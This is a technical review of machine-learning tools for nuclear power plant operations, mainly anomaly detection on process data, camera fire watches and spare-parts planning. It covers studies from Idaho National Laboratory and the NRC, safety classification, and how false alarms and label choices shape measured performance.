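# AI tools in nuclear power plant operations: safety and assurance of anomaly prediction, automated fire watch and spare-parts optimisation

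## What the three tools do and how a plant decides what it may rely on

Nuclear power plants are trying out machine learning, in which a computer program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Three uses concern everyday operations: finding early signs of equipment trouble in measurements, detecting fire in video, and deciding which spare parts to stock. All three affect safety, even though none needs to control the reactor, because each takes over some of the watching, checking or planning that keeps safety equipment working.

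Much of the motive for using these tools is to save money. Al Rashdan (2020), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Automating Nuclear Operations and Work Processes*, wrote that fire patrols can cost a plant more than $1 million a month and that smaller stocks of spare parts could free tens of millions of dollars. Al Rashdan works at Idaho National Laboratory, the US Department of Energy laboratory that has done much of the research on these tools. The paper gives no calculation for either figure, so they indicate the size of the incentive rather than a proven saving.

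### The daily work of a plant

A reactor splits uranium atoms in a chain reaction, producing heat that makes steam to turn a turbine and generator. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long after shutdown, so pumps, valves and power supplies have to keep the fuel cool even when the plant produces no electricity. Much of the plant's routine work is meant to make sure this equipment will work when needed.

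In the control room, licensed operators watch pressures, temperatures, flows and water levels around the clock, and alarms sound when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The technical specifications in the plant's licence set operating limits and list the checks that operators must repeat at specified intervals. In one common check, operators confirm that the reading from each instrument channel of a safety system is within an acceptable range. Other operators walk through the buildings to read local gauges, log the values and check for leaks or unusual noise. Plants have several thousand analog instruments, according to *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021), and keeping the logs by hand takes time and can lead to mistakes.

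Maintenance crews service some equipment by the calendar and some according to its measured condition. Either way, a planner has to bring together technicians, procedures, permits and parts before a job can start. Parts often cause problems. In *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (Al Rashdan, Tylecote and colleagues, 2024), seven people at a large US nuclear operating company describe how components become obsolete during a plant's long life, and how planners often learn that a part is missing just before the work should begin. The planner then defers the job, which affects the rest of the schedule.

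Fire protection has three layers: preventing fires, quickly detecting and putting out those that start, and protecting equipment so that the plant can shut down safely even if a fire is not put out. When part of this protection is missing, for example because a sprinkler system is under repair, the plant posts a fire watch, a trained person who observes or patrols the area to find fire or fire hazards. The watch is then a compensatory measure, meaning that it temporarily makes up for the missing protection. Plants also post fire watches during hot work such as welding. A "continuous" watch may in practice mean an inspection every 15 minutes, while other watches involve inspections hourly, every six hours or once in a 12-hour shift.

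### Inputs, outputs and the cost of a wrong answer

An anomaly-prediction tool takes in streams of plant measurements. In a common design, a model estimates what each measurement should be in the current operating state, and the software subtracts this estimate from the real value to get the residual. Suppose a pump bearing has an alarm limit of 90°C, the model predicts 62°C for the present load and room temperature, and the sensor reads 71°C. No alarm sounds, but the 9°C residual may count as an anomaly, which is a departure from the expected pattern whether or not any limit has been crossed. An engineer or operator receives the output and decides whether to investigate.

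Such warnings could be very valuable. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, two fans that cool the drywell, the compartment around the reactor vessel, failed within weeks of each other in 2018 and caused a six-day outage. Al Rashdan described inferring a fan's condition from other sensors around it. If the tool misses a fault like this, staff get no warning and the machine may fail. A false warning leads to an unnecessary inspection, and after a long run of them staff learn to stop checking. The operating company in the 2024 interviews already used anomaly-detection software, and its staff named unreliable sensors as a major problem. A drifting sensor and a failing machine can produce the same residual, and the company's software was poor at distinguishing the two.

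An automated fire watch classifies each image or short stretch of video as fire or no fire, and alerts someone in the control room or the fire brigade when it detects a fire. The Idaho researchers imagined a portable version, on a cart or in a suitcase, that staff could set up wherever they would otherwise need a patrol. A false alarm sends someone to check something harmless, such as a reflection, while a miss lets a fire grow in a place assumed to lack some of its normal protection already. The detector also cannot fully replace a person on fire watch, who can notice hazards such as a pile of oily rags before anything burns.

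Spare-parts software works from records instead of sensor signals. It uses planned jobs, past use of each part, the quantity in store and the lead time (the time between ordering a part and having it ready for use) to recommend a stock level or order to planners and buyers. Idaho's approach links inventory to the demand expected from upcoming work, so that the plant can lower the minimum quantity it holds. Too high a recommendation ties up money in excess stock, while too low a recommendation may lead to a stockout, in which a needed part is not in store and the plant has to postpone a repair or leave a machine out of service for longer.

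The availability of spare parts also limits how useful an anomaly detector can be. Three weeks' notice of a bearing failure helps much less if a new bearing takes six months to arrive. Al Rashdan and colleagues found that, at the company they studied, condition-based maintenance cuts unnecessary work but requires parts to be available at shorter notice.

### Advising staff, replacing a check, acting on the plant

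The same model can carry very different risks depending on how its output is used. One of the two cases in the 2021 Idaho report is a camera system that reads analog gauges. If the system displays a second reading beside the one an operator has logged, its role is only advisory. The operator's check remains in place, and a software error either wastes some time or goes unnoticed harmlessly.

If the plant stops sending an operator to read those gauges and uses the camera's readings to satisfy its technical specifications, the same model now replaces a human check. The plant is then taking credit for the tool, which means counting on it in the licence or safety analysis to meet a requirement. Al Rashdan and colleagues concluded that a plant would need a licence amendment before using the system this way. A miss now matters more because no person makes the check that would have caught it.

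If the plant connected the model's output to equipment, a reading could start a pump or shut down the reactor. The Idaho study excluded this use and assumed monitoring only. When a tool can act on the plant, its false alarms can also have physical effects. An unnecessary reactor shutdown puts demands on cooling equipment and takes a power station off the grid, and a needless water spray can damage electrical cabinets. For the other two tools, the equivalent would be an anomaly detector that trips a pump, or purchasing software that places orders without a buyer's approval.

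A tool meant to advise operators can gradually replace their checks without anyone deciding that it should. Operators who have seen a tool be right for a year may check the gauge less carefully, and the human check then becomes mostly a formality. Plants can also come to use a tool's advice as evidence. Some US plant owners have begun to use data and risk trends to show that their maintenance is effective, in place of an older method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had endorsed. The NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* noted in 2022 that the inspectors stationed at those plants now have to understand the analytical tools behind the claim.

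### Safety-related, risk-significant and everything else

How much proof a tool needs depends on its job, and plants have long had a way of ranking jobs. The NRC's *Safety-related* entry applies the term to equipment, procedures and controls that must keep working during and after design-basis events, the accidents a plant is designed to withstand. The NRC regulation *§ 54.4 Scope* lists the functions they must protect, including keeping the reactor's cooling circuit intact and shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down. The system that automatically shuts down the reactor is safety-related, and so are the signals that start emergency cooling pumps. Software in such systems falls under the same strict quality-assurance programme as the hardware.

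This definition comes from a type of analysis used to check whether a plant can survive a fixed set of accidents. That analysis largely leaves out how likely each accident is, as well as combinations of failures outside the set. Plants therefore also carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often chains of failures would damage the core or release radioactivity. Some equipment that is not classed as safety-related still has a considerable effect on this risk, for instance because it would help in a station blackout, when the plant loses its normal and emergency alternating-current power. Such equipment is called risk-significant and usually receives extra quality measures, though not the full set applied to safety-related equipment. For the remaining equipment, the main regulatory requirement is that it must not interfere with safety-related systems.

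A US rule from 2004 combines the two rankings. The rule, *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a function as safety-significant if its loss could seriously weaken defence in depth, reduce safety margins or increase risk. The NRC combines this test with the older label in a two-by-two grid, which gives four Risk-Informed Safety Classes (RISC).

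| Class | Safety-related | Safety-significant | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Yes | Keep existing requirements and confirm that they support the performance assumed in the risk analysis |
| RISC-2 | No | Yes | Confirm that its treatment supports the assumed performance, and monitor that performance |
| RISC-3 | Yes | No | Show with reasonable confidence that the equipment still works, through inspection, tests and repairs; several special requirements fall away |
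| RISC-4 | No | No | Apply ordinary industrial practice; the same special requirements fall away |

The scheme is voluntary, and a plant must apply for a licence amendment to use it. A panel with expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, operations and engineering then sorts whole systems, so a plant cannot pick out single components for lighter treatment. The risk assessment used in the sorting needs an outside peer review, and the plant must revisit the results at least once every two refuelling outages. The NRC allows alternative treatment where significance is low and leaves the requirements unchanged where it is high.

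Under a graded approach, the rigour that a plant must show rises with the consequence of failure. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, applies this to software. It sets four integrity levels according to how likely a failure is and how it would affect the plant, people and the environment. Al Rashdan and colleagues equate level 4 with safety-related software and suggest that a vision system with a lesser role could justify a lower level and lighter checks. An algorithm's safety class therefore depends on its use. An anomaly detector that advises on an office ventilation fan needs little proof, but the same code would need a great deal if it replaced a required check on emergency cooling.

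American rules may soon rely more on this principle. In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed an optional set of quality-assurance criteria with explicit directions for grading requirements by safety and risk. It would also let plants use calculated risk figures to show that a modification raises the chance of an accident or malfunction by no more than a minimal amount. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gave 31 August as the deadline for public comments. The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalised its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order, on a different subject.

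### Training, testing and the ways a good score can mislead

To grade a tool, a plant needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They use the training data to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers. They use the validation data to compare versions and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to score the finished model. The 2021 Idaho report describes setting aside 10 to 20 per cent of the examples for testing and often splitting the rest about 70/30 between training and validation.

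Keeping the training and test sets separate guards against overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does poorly on new ones. This safeguard fails if the sets overlap. Large public image collections often share pictures, so a developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may unknowingly test the model on images it was trained on and get a misleadingly high score.

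The two error rates that matter most are the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases that a detector wrongly flags, and the miss rate, which is the share of real faults or fires that it fails to flag. Lowering one usually raises the other. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so a lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more normal cases. Parts forecasting has a similar trade-off between stockouts and surplus stock, though a forecast can be wrong by a few parts or by many.

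The miss rate is especially hard to measure at a nuclear plant, because plants work hard to prevent the failures that a developer would need as examples. A detector that catches all 20 of the independent faults in its test set could still have a true miss rate of almost 14 per cent, since a detector with that miss rate would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20 (0.86^20 is about 0.05). Simulated faults can provide more examples, but they are useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles the plant.

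Even a well-measured error rate applies only to data like the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new pump, an unusually warm river or a rarely used operating mode can shift process measurements. For cameras, Al Rashdan and colleagues list fires of an unusual colour and images degraded by heat, humidity or radiation. They also note that if many of the training pictures of fires include a firefighter, the model may learn to flag firefighters as fire. Test pictures from the same source would contain the same pairing, so the mistake would not show up until a firefighter walked through the plant on an ordinary day.

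### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Staff who receive an alarm want to know how likely it is to be real. Neither error rate answers this, because the answer also depends on how common the event is. Let *p* be the share of all cases in which a fault is present, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

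P(fault | alarm) = *p*(1 − *m*) / ( *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* )

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real faults and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are normal but still raise an alarm.

An anomaly detector with a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent each can still raise about ten false alarms for every real one. If 100 of 100,000 hourly readings come from a machine with a fault, the detector flags 99 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 normal readings. Only 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are real, although it classifies 99 per cent of all readings correctly. Accuracy alone is a poor measure for rare events, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9 per cent.

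Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about half. As a rule of thumb, alarms are more often real than false only when the false-alarm rate is lower than the share of cases with a fault.

Fire is rarer still, and a camera that makes one decision every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 a year. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, each camera would produce roughly 350 false alarms a year. They would probably arrive in clusters, since a plume of steam that triggers a false alarm in one image is likely to trigger another in the next.

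A second detector can make alarms considerably more reliable. If one with the same error rates checked each alarm in the earlier example, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 91 per cent of the alarms it confirmed would be real. However, the miss rate would roughly double, to 2 per cent. Independence is also hard to get, because two cameras that face the same steam, or two models trained on the same pictures, tend to make the same mistakes. Often the second check is a person who goes to look. Ten wasted walks for each real fault may be acceptable for an advisory tool, but a tool that shut down the reactor by itself would cause ten needless shutdowns for each necessary one.

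## Finding subtle process anomalies in plant data: the Idaho National Laboratory studies

The fan failures at the Cooper plant in 2018 gave Idaho National Laboratory a test case for anomaly prediction. Engineers normally spot a worn bearing by its vibration, but Cooper's fans had no vibration sensors and the plant could not easily add any inside the drywell. However, the plant computer had stored temperatures, humidities and flows from around the fans. In *Subtle Process-Anomalies Detection Using Machine-Learning Methods*, Al Rashdan, Griffel and colleagues (2019) looked for early signs of the failures in those records.

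### The fans and their data

The drywell at Cooper is full of nitrogen and has a design temperature limit of 57°C. Four fans, labelled A to D, blow the nitrogen over water-filled coils, and the Missouri River carries the heat away. The drywell usually stays near 44°C from autumn to spring but reaches 52 to 54°C in summer, when the river is warmer. A rise of several degrees therefore does not necessarily indicate a fault. Fan D failed on 11 May 2018 and fan A on 26 May, each because an outer bearing gave way after about 18 months of service.

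The team chose 36 signals. Each fan had its own inlet temperature, outlet temperature and dew point, and the other 24 signals, such as reactor power and temperatures elsewhere in the drywell, applied to all four fans. Because most signals were shared, it was easier to detect a problem than to tell which fan was causing it. The plant computer logged each signal about once a minute, producing tens of millions of records a year, and many were bad. The outlet sensor of fan B, for instance, recorded exactly the same value from early May until late September 2018, and other sensors recorded long runs of zeros. The team removed these stretches. The remaining data contained only two known mechanical failures and two known sensor failures.

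### Three methods and one early warning

The team first tried K-means, which sorts moments in the record into clusters with similar readings. They flagged as anomalies the 1, 2, 3 or 5 per cent of moments farthest from the centre of their cluster. Only the 5 per cent setting caught the failure of fan D, one day ahead, and it also raised several false alarms. Condensing the signals into a few combined ones reduced the false alarms but did not remove them. Flagging a fixed share also produces alarms even in a year without faults.

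The second method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values, so an unusual moment is separated from the rest after only a few splits. It missed the failure of fan D entirely when applied to the original signals. It detected the failure in the condensed signals, but with what the team called "an enormous misclassification rate".

Both methods ignore the order of events, but a temperature that is normal in July may be unusual in March. The third method was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next. It used ten hours of readings to predict a fan's outlet temperature for the following hour.

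Most such detectors raise an alarm when the real temperature differs from the prediction. The team worried that such alarms would come too late, so they instead trained the network on a normal period, added a new day of data and trained it again. If the new day fitted the old pattern, the network could still reproduce the old temperatures. If it did not, adjusting to the new day made the network's predictions of the old temperatures worse, and the software marked the new day as anomalous.

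This test detected a change at fan D on 3 May, eight days before the fan failed, and one at fan B two days before that fan's outlet sensor froze. It missed the failure of fan A. The eight-day figure comes from a single machine, whose failure date the team already knew, and the team gave no count of the LSTM's false alarms over the rest of the record. The result is good evidence that the plant's data contained an early sign of the fault, but much weaker evidence that an engineer using the method in April 2018 could have told this alarm from others.

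### From prediction to alarm

A year later the laboratory returned to the same fans with the more usual approach. Al Rashdan, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues (2020), in *An Applied Strategy for Using Empirical and Hybrid Models in Online Monitoring*, start by splitting each measurement into two parts:

*x*(*t*) = *x̂*(*t*) + *r*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the measured value at time *t*, *x̂*(*t*) is the value the model predicts for normal operation, and *r*(*t*) is the residual. There is no single correct way to split the signal into prediction and residual. A very flexible model can reproduce almost any movement in the signal, including faults, and leave nothing in the residual to detect, while a crude model leaves the effects of weather and reactor power in the residual, where they look like faults.

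The team trained one small neural network for each fan. Its inputs were the fan's inlet temperature and dew point, together with readings from around the drywell, and its output was the fan's outlet temperature. Training made the mean squared error as small as possible over *n* hours of normal operation:

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)²

The team left out hours when the plant ran below 99 per cent of full power. The networks' typical error on normal data not used in training was 0.25 to 0.8°C, depending on the fan.

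The simplest alarm rule measures each residual against the usual spread:

alarm if |*r*(*t*) − *μ*| / *σ* > *k*

In this formula *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals in normal operation, and *k* is the threshold, often 2 or 3. One large residual may be mere noise, though, so the Idaho team judged ten days at a time. They compared the variance of the residuals in a ten-day window (*s*²_w) with their variance in normal operation (*s*²_B):

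*F* = *s*²_w / *s*²_B

The software flagged a window when *F* was so high that chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time if the true variances were equal. With about 240 hourly values in a window, a variance only about one-sixth above normal is enough to trigger a flag. The rule can miss a constant offset, such as a residual that stays at 5°C throughout the window, because variance measures how much the residuals scatter.

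The team tested the four networks on 56 windows:

| What happened during or just after the window | Windows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A fan failed | 2 | 2 |
| A temperature sensor failed | 2 | 2 |
| The plant ran at reduced power | 6 | 6 |
| Nothing known | 46 | 10 |

The detector flagged all ten windows that the team had labelled anomalous, and half of its 20 alarms were correct by those labels. But six of the correct alarms marked reductions in power, which operators would already have known about. Only two of the 20 came before a fan failure. The overall accuracy was 82 per cent, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored the same, because 46 of the 56 windows were normal.

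The false-alarm rate was 22 per cent, although a 5 per cent test should have flagged only two or three of the normal windows. One likely reason is that the test treats hourly residuals as independent, but a model that reads half a degree too low at noon will probably still read too low at one o'clock. Another possible reason, suggested by Al Rashdan and colleagues, is that some of the "normal" windows contained real problems that nobody had recorded. They thought plant staff could check such alarms and would find many of them genuine.

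The networks did better than the 2019 method on fan A. Its predicted and measured temperatures diverged about two days before the failure, and fan D's diverged about seven days before. But the team drew the training data from a record that ran until May 2019, so the networks could learn from the year after the failures. A tool running at the plant in May 2018 would not have had that data.

### Why labels are the bottleneck

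Two fan failures in tens of millions of records are too few to train a model to recognise a failing fan. Developers therefore train on healthy data alone and treat any departure from it as suspect. *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training* recommends this approach for nuclear power because failure data are so rare. Training then doesn't require labels marking which stretches of data are faulty, but developers still need those labels to test whether the detector works.

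Plants rarely know when a fault began, because work orders and failure reports give the date on which someone noticed the problem. *Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark, 2023) shows how much this matters for a feedwater pump, which returns water to the reactor. Staff at a boiling-water plant had found the pump close to failure during a routine tour. The team, from the manufacturer GE and the plant operator Constellation, had ten months of hourly data from 35 signals. Their network used five hours of readings to predict the next two, and it raised an alert when the combined residual was large and came mostly from a few signals.

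The first relevant alert came 5 days and 10 hours before staff found the problem. It then faded, and alerts became persistent only 2 days and 18 hours before the discovery. If the fault label starts at the first alert, the record contains 995 faulty hours, of which the detector caught 750, or 75 per cent. If only anomalies that persist for at least four hours count, there are 881 faulty hours, and the same 750 detections are 85 per cent of the total. The ten-point improvement comes entirely from the change in labels.

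The count of false alarms also depends on judgement. The alerts fell into 13 periods, and Saxena and colleagues reported that none was false, after plant experts had matched each alert to something in the records. Six periods involved the pump shaft running off-centre, three involved vibration sensors that were broken or had lost power, and four involved operators adjusting the oxygen level in the water. The adjustments did change the data, but alerts about them were no use as warnings, and staff suggested suppressing them. An evaluator who counted those four periods as false alarms would report that 9 of the 13 were correct.

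Plants do have one large source of possible labels, the condition reports that staff write whenever they find a problem. One plant had already built software that sorts these reports by whether they indicate an anomaly. Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2021), in *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants*, asked whether such partial labels could improve a detector. They expected several kinds of error in these labels. The sorting software may misread a report. A report about one machine may omit others affected by the same fault. Staff may also write the report late, so that the early part of the fault, which matters most for early warning, stays in the data as normal.

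One of their methods, deep semi-supervised anomaly detection, tolerates missing labels. A neural network turns each stretch of data into a point, and training pulls the points towards a common centre while pushing known faults away from it. Leaving out a term that discourages overfitting, training minimises

(1/*N*) [ Σ *d*ᵢ² + *η* Σ (*d*ⱼ²)^*y*ⱼ ]

where *N* is the number of points and *d* is a point's distance from the centre. The first sum covers unlabelled data and the second covers labelled data, with *η* setting how much the labels count. The label *y* is +1 for normal data and −1 for a fault. An exponent of −1 turns *d*² into 1/*d*², so the total falls as a known fault moves further out. Once training is over, the distance serves as the anomaly score.

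Farber and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew exactly when each anomaly began. They modelled weights on springs and created ten anomalies over five simulated years by slowly changing the stiffness and damping. With one weight, labels helped because scores rose during real anomalies and fell during normal periods. With every anomaly labelled, the network detected all ten. With three weights, labelling two anomalies seemed to give worse results than labelling none. Two examples could not represent every kind of fault, because any of the three springs could change, and a nuclear plant can fail in many more ways.

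These tests also don't establish whether the method gives early warning, because the team counted an anomaly as detected if the score crossed the threshold at any point before the anomaly ended. Only the fifth year, with two anomalies, was new to the network.

Their second method removes the main patterns in the data, then uses labels to choose, from the faint, noise-like patterns that remain, the ones that respond most strongly to known faults. In a simplified reactor simulation, one of these patterns responded sharply to a brief anomaly but not at all to a lasting one. A plant whose only labels came from brief faults might well choose that pattern. Combining several patterns helped in the simulation, but the developers knew it contained both kinds of anomaly.

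### How many alarms a whole plant would get

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one signal can swamp the staff when software watches a whole plant. Suppose it scores 1,000 signals once a minute, and each score has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a false alarm. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the plant can expect

1,000 × 1,440 × 0.00001 = 14.4 false alarms a day

If each false alarm takes an engineer an hour to investigate, that is nearly two people's full working day. This example already uses a strict threshold, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm means setting *k* at about 4.4 standard deviations for normally distributed residuals. With the more familiar *k* = 3, the same plant would get about 3,900 false alarms a day. Real residuals usually include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so a plant has to count false alarms on its own data instead of relying on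 the formula.

Scoring less often does not solve the problem by itself. The 2020 Cooper detector scored each fan only once every ten days, but it wrongly flagged 22 per cent of normal windows. Applied to 1,000 machines, it would produce about 22 false alarms a day.

These numbers fit what happens in practice. Several plants often share a monitoring centre, whose staff look for subtle anomalies in all of them. According to Farber and colleagues, such a centre typically has a backlog of tens to hundreds of flagged anomalies, and false alarms are a main cause. A real warning can wait in that queue for days or weeks, so an eight-day lead time can run out before anyone reviews it.

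Software can reduce the load by grouping alarms from the same machine, or by waiting until a signal has stayed abnormal for some time. But in the feedwater-pump study, requiring an alert to last four hours would have shortened the warning by 2 days and 16 hours.

### Detectors for hundreds or thousands of signals

Naito, Taguchi and colleagues (2021) at the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba aimed to monitor a whole plant with few false alarms. *Anomaly sign detection by monitoring thousands of process values* describes their design, which combines two autoencoders, one for windows of time and one for deviations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its inputs into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds them. If trained on normal data, it rebuilds normal patterns well and unfamiliar ones poorly, and the difference between input and output is called the residual. The group tested the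 design on 3,100 simulated signals from a large boiling-water reactor, including rapid changes of operating mode, and reported early detection with no false alarms except in one case.

This is a much better result than the Idaho team got at Cooper, but the simulated data were also much easier to work with. A simulation has no forgotten repairs, and its sensors fail only when the developer makes them fail. A result of zero false alarms is also stronger evidence when it covers more hours of normal operation. With 3,100 signals scored each minute, the false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 from the earlier example would produce about 45 false alarms a day.

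The group has since tried the method on real data from an operating thermal power station, though not from a nuclear plant (Taguchi, Naito and colleagues, 2025, *Performance Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection by Two-Stage Autoencoder*). The newer version is meant to avoid false alarms caused by two unrelated signals that happen to move together in the training data. It kept false alarms down and detected repair work that the comparison methods had missed. Repair work is a real departure from normal, so this shows that the detector is sensitive, but the plant's staff already knew about the repairs.

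A detector's performance also depends on the severity of the test faults. Kim and Zhang (2025), in *A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants*, compared four ways of reconstructing 239 simulated signals and two ways of deciding when a residual is anomalous, under varying environmental conditions and at different levels of malfunction. Testing each level separately keeps success on severe faults from hiding failure on slight ones, which early warning is meant to catch.

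Their measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of faults detected against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Kim and Zhang weight these areas and show how the scoring can reflect engineers' preferences. This is useful because an unweighted area mostly reflects thresholds that would cause too many false alarms for any plant to use. At 1,000 signals a minute, only the far left of the curve matters, where the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000.

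Real nuclear data are still less common in this research. Mohamed, Tansel and Tosunoglu (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Learning Techniques for Health Monitoring of Nuclear Systems*, used records from the Surry plant in Virginia. They used an algorithm to group similar plant conditions without labels, then trained other networks to assign labels, which the networks did "to an acceptable level". That phrase is hard to compare with a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Sorting a plant's data into recognisable conditions is also easier than noticing a fault that has never occurred there.

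### New operating states, slow drift and bad sensors

The most common weakness of detectors that learn normal behaviour from past data is that they work poorly in plant states the data doesn't cover, as happened at Cooper. When fan D failed, the other three had to cool the drywell. The 2019 network had no examples of three fans running in similar plant conditions, so everything looked new and it missed the failure of fan A two weeks later. The team thought the network needed more time to learn the new state. A detector may be least useful just after a first failure, when the plant has lost its spare capacity and a warning about the next one matters most.

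A distribution shift like this more often produces false alarms. In *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, Yun, Jiang and colleagues expect current methods to work very well at stable full power, because most plants run that way nearly all the time and have plenty of data from it. Start-ups and power changes supply far fewer examples. The Idaho laboratory worked on this problem in *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions* (2023). A plant can instead switch the detector off in unfamiliar states, but it should then report how much of the time the detector is working. Saxena and colleagues reported that their model covered 93 per cent of the hours on record and that the rest were outages.

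Regular retraining helps a model keep up with legitimate changes, but it can also lead the model to treat a fault as normal. Suppose a worsening fault raises a temperature by 0.5°C a month and the alarm threshold is a residual of 2°C. A fixed model raises the alarm after about four months. A model retrained every month on the latest data never shows a residual much above 0.5°C, however hot the machine gets. Al Rashdan and colleagues warned in 2019 that small anomalies can "become part of the new norm". Engineers can keep an older model running alongside the new one as a check, though the older model will also raise alarms about every harmless change since its training.

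A faulty sensor can cause alarms about equipment that is working normally, because each reading helps to predict others. In a simple model that predicts one signal as a weighted sum of the rest, an error of *δ* in an input with weight *a* shifts the prediction by *aδ*. If a sensor with a weight of 0.3 reads 10°C too high, the prediction for a healthy sensor rises by 3°C and its residual falls by the same amount. At Cooper, the four fans' networks shared many inputs, so a single faulty sensor could disturb all four predictions. A slowly drifting sensor or a signal falsified by an attacker is much harder to recognise than a dead sensor, which often leaves zeros or a frozen value that software can filter out.

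One remedy is to replace a doubtful reading with an estimate from other sensors. In 2020 Al Rashdan and colleagues did this with a physics simulation of the Cooper fans. When they replaced each fan's measured inlet temperature with an LSTM estimate, the simulation's average error in predicting the outlet temperature fell from 4–7 per cent to 1–5 per cent. But the estimates also made a fault harder to see. When one fan failed, the simulation showed a less clear jump in temperature at the other fans than it did with the measured values.

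## Testing an anomaly detector on simulated pump faults for the US regulator

Cooper's records contained only two fan failures, and nobody knew exactly when either fault had begun. A simulator avoids both problems because engineers can trigger the same fault hundreds of times and know to the second when it started. Researchers at the NRC used a simulator to build their own detector, partly so that the agency's staff would understand such tools before plants propose them. US plants must test certain pumps and valves at set intervals, and continuous monitoring might help them meet those requirements. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detector performed on simulated pump faults.

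### Six faults and seven signals

Recirculation pumps push water through the core of a boiling-water reactor. The flow affects the reactor's power, so a pump fault can change the power reading as well as the pump's own readings. The team used a full-scope simulator, a computer model of a whole plant on which operators normally train. They simulated three faults in each of two pumps: failure of the upper shaft seal, failure of the lower shaft seal, and a runaway, in which the pump speeds up out of control. They used expert judgement to choose seven of the 46 recorded signals: the reactor power and, for each pump, the flow and the two seal pressures.

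The detector was an autoencoder built from LSTM layers, combining the memory of the network used at Cooper with the compress-and-rebuild design used at Toshiba. It learned from about four hours of simulated full-power operation, sampled once a second. In use, it rebuilt short windows of the seven signals and raised an alarm when the mean squared error between the rebuilt and original signals was too large.

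A second network, the classifier, identified the fault. For each of the six faults, the team simulated 500 one-minute runs, with severities from 0.1 to 50 per cent in steps of 0.1. They shuffled the 3,000 runs and used 2,400 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. The classifier was 99.92 per cent accurate, but shuffling made the test easy. For example, a test run at 10.2 per cent severity probably had nearly identical runs in the training set at 10.1 and 10.3 per cent.

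The classifier's last layer turns six raw scores *z* into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*P*(fault *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The six probabilities always add up to 1, and "no fault" is not among the options. The classifier therefore outputs a fault even when the pumps are healthy, so the detector must screen out normal operation first.

### What the detector caught

For the final test, the team ran both networks on 27 one-hour simulations. Each began with normal operation, and a fault of 0.1 to 50 per cent severity started after 10 to 30 minutes. The detector found the fault in every run, and the classifier classified every fault correctly. The average delay was 7.4 seconds, and the 95th percentile was 42.5 seconds.

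These delays measure how soon the detector noticed a sudden fault, so they can't be compared with the eight days of warning at Cooper, which measure how long before a breakdown a worn bearing became visible. Even if the 27 runs were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 10 per cent, and the runs all started from the same plant state.

The false alarms are more worrying. The team first set the threshold at the largest error seen in training, but errors during normal operation sometimes exceeded it, so they doubled the threshold. The average training error was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts the new threshold at least ten standard deviations above the average. Even clean, simulated data at steady power evidently varied more than it had in the four hours used for training.

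Villarreal and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the new threshold, and their test could not have measured a low one. The 27 runs contain only about 8.5 hours of operation before the first fault. A detector averaging eight false alarms a day would have about a 6 per cent chance of raising none in that time. The normal stretches may also largely repeat one another, because the simulator's data are deterministic.

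### The leak it could not see

The team then tried a seventh fault, a leak in a heat-exchanger tube, and the detector could not tell it from normal operation. They also trained a new classifier on all seven faults, using the same seven signals. It performed worse than the original, and adding the leak made it worse at learning the first six faults. The likely reason is that the chosen signals barely responded to the leak, in which case more training runs would not have helped.

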